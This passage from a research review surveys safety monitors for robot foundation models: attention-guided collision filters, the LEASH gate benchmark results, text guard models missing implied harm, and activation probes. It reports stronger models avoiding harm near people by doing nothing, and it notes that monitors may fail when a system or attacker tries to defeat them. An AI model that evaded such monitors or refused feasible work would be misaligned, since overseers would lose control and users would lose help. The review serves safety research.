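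The researchers ran each simulated task 50 times. When obstacles moved, the policy without a filter hit something in 76% of runs, averaged over four groups of tasks. A filter that located the obstacle only once, at the start, reduced this to 71%, and the attention-guided filter reduced it to 27%. The share of runs that succeeded without a collision rose from 21% with no filter to 56% with the attention-guided filter. When obstacles stayed still, the filter that located the obstacle once had slightly fewer collisions than the attention-guided filter (21% of runs compared with 27%).

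This is good evidence for tracking obstacles continuously but weak evidence for reading attention, because the simpler filter used a fixed obstacle position and was bound to fail once the obstacle moved. A fairer baseline would track objects the same way and take the target from the written instruction. The filter also protects only the gripper, so the robot's elbow can still hit things.

The same head's attention to the target before the first pickup predicted whether a run would fail. Across 80 long runs, 36 of which failed, this prediction had an AUC of 0.89, compared with a near-chance 0.55 for attention to the destination.

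### Checks outside the policy

The filter takes its target from the policy, so if π0.5 mistakes a glass for the soup can, the filter stops treating the glass as an obstacle. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen et al., 2026) argues for separate safety modules, partly to keep a model's errors out of its safety checks. It also argues that no single check is enough, because a collision filter can't recognize when handing over a knife is dangerous, and a language model that can is too slow to prevent a collision. It therefore proposes one gate for plans and another for movement commands, which engineers could test and update independently. The paper supports this design with examples rather than an experiment.

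*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested external gates on general-purpose models that control robot arms. Its benchmark, RoboRisk, has 92 simulated tasks and 13 physical ones. Some requests are dangerous in themselves, such as putting a phone in water. Others are harmless, but the task involves a dangerous route, a hazard that appears midway, a misleading note in the scene, or a fact from an earlier round that the robot must remember, such as an allergy.

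LEASH gives the controlling model 13 written safety rules and adds three gates, which review the request, each proposed action, and gripper openings and pouring just before they happen. At each gate, a fast model takes the camera images and returns a safety score. For example, when a controlling model planned to carry a cup of water over a laptop, a gate rejected the plan and the controlling model found another route. The table shows harmful runs, including near misses such as carrying a knife over a hand. Each simulated figure comes from 276 runs.

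| Model | Simulated, no LEASH | Simulated, LEASH | Physical, no LEASH | Physical, LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 0% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 1.4% | 5 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 5.8% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | 12.7% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | – | 3 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Grok 4.7 | – | – | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

Safe completions rose for every model, and the extra time was under 2% for the two GPT models that the researchers timed. But 13 runs without harm are compatible with a true harm rate of up to about 20%. The written rules may also explain much of the gain. The models without LEASH never saw these rules, and several closely match the test tasks, including one against carrying open drinks over objects that must stay dry. The request gate blocked only about half of the unsafe simulated requests, and the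 two stronger GPT models, which had the rules, refused the rest themselves. Zhu and colleagues did not test the rules without the gates.

Near people, the stronger models often avoided harm by doing nothing. On the physical robot, four of the five models never managed to move a cleaver around a hand or pass someone a knife safely, with or without LEASH. Zhu and colleagues could not compare their gates with internal monitors because outsiders cannot access the models' activations.

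### Harm without failure

SAFE, Hide-and-Seek and the action-only monitors all learn or measure whether a robot completes its task, so a robot that skilfully does something harmful counts as a success. Gupta notes that any monitor that uses only actions cannot detect smooth movements towards a wrong target.

*What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (Karne and Balaji, 2026) came closest to testing competent harm. Karne and Balaji added reasons to the instructions for five ordinary simulated tasks. One instruction was to put cream cheese in a bowl to make a dog sick. π0.5 completed the task in 95% to 97% of runs, whether the reason was harmless or harmful. The table shows the percentage of instructions that each monitor flagged. Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard are models that screen text.

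| Monitor | Harmless | Harm implied | Harm stated | Harm announced bluntly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0 | 6 | 33 | 92 |
| WildGuard | 0 | 0 | 0 | 98 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0 | 0 | 2 | 94 |
| Probe on π0.5 | 2 | 12 | 16 | 16 |
| People | 10 | 82 | 96 | 100 |

The external guards were far better than the internal probe at catching blunt harmful requests. The probe did slightly better on implied harm, but this means little because it had a higher false-alarm rate and its threshold was based on few examples. In the VLM that π0.5 started from, probes separated harmful from harmless instructions almost perfectly, and robot training weakened this separation most for implied harm. But a classifier that only counted words did nearly as well as the original VLM's probes, so those probes may have detected vocabulary rather than intent.

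In this experiment the harmful purpose was the user's, and π0.5 ignored it. None of these studies tested a monitor on a robot that had itself learned a harmful goal and pursued it well. *Concept-Based Dictionary Learning for Inference-Time Safety in Vision Language Action Models* (2026) proposes searching a policy's activations for a small set of unsafe concepts, such as handing a knife to a child, but recognising a dangerous act is different from identifying a goal. Deception probes have mostly been studied in text models. Any monitor may also become unreliable when a system or an attacker tries to defeat it.

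Researchers could start with a harmless version of the missing test. π0.5 already reaches smoothly for the wrong place when objects move. Researchers could train a monitor only on clumsy failures, such as dropped cans and missed grasps, and then check whether it raises an alarm when the arm smoothly picks up the wrong object.
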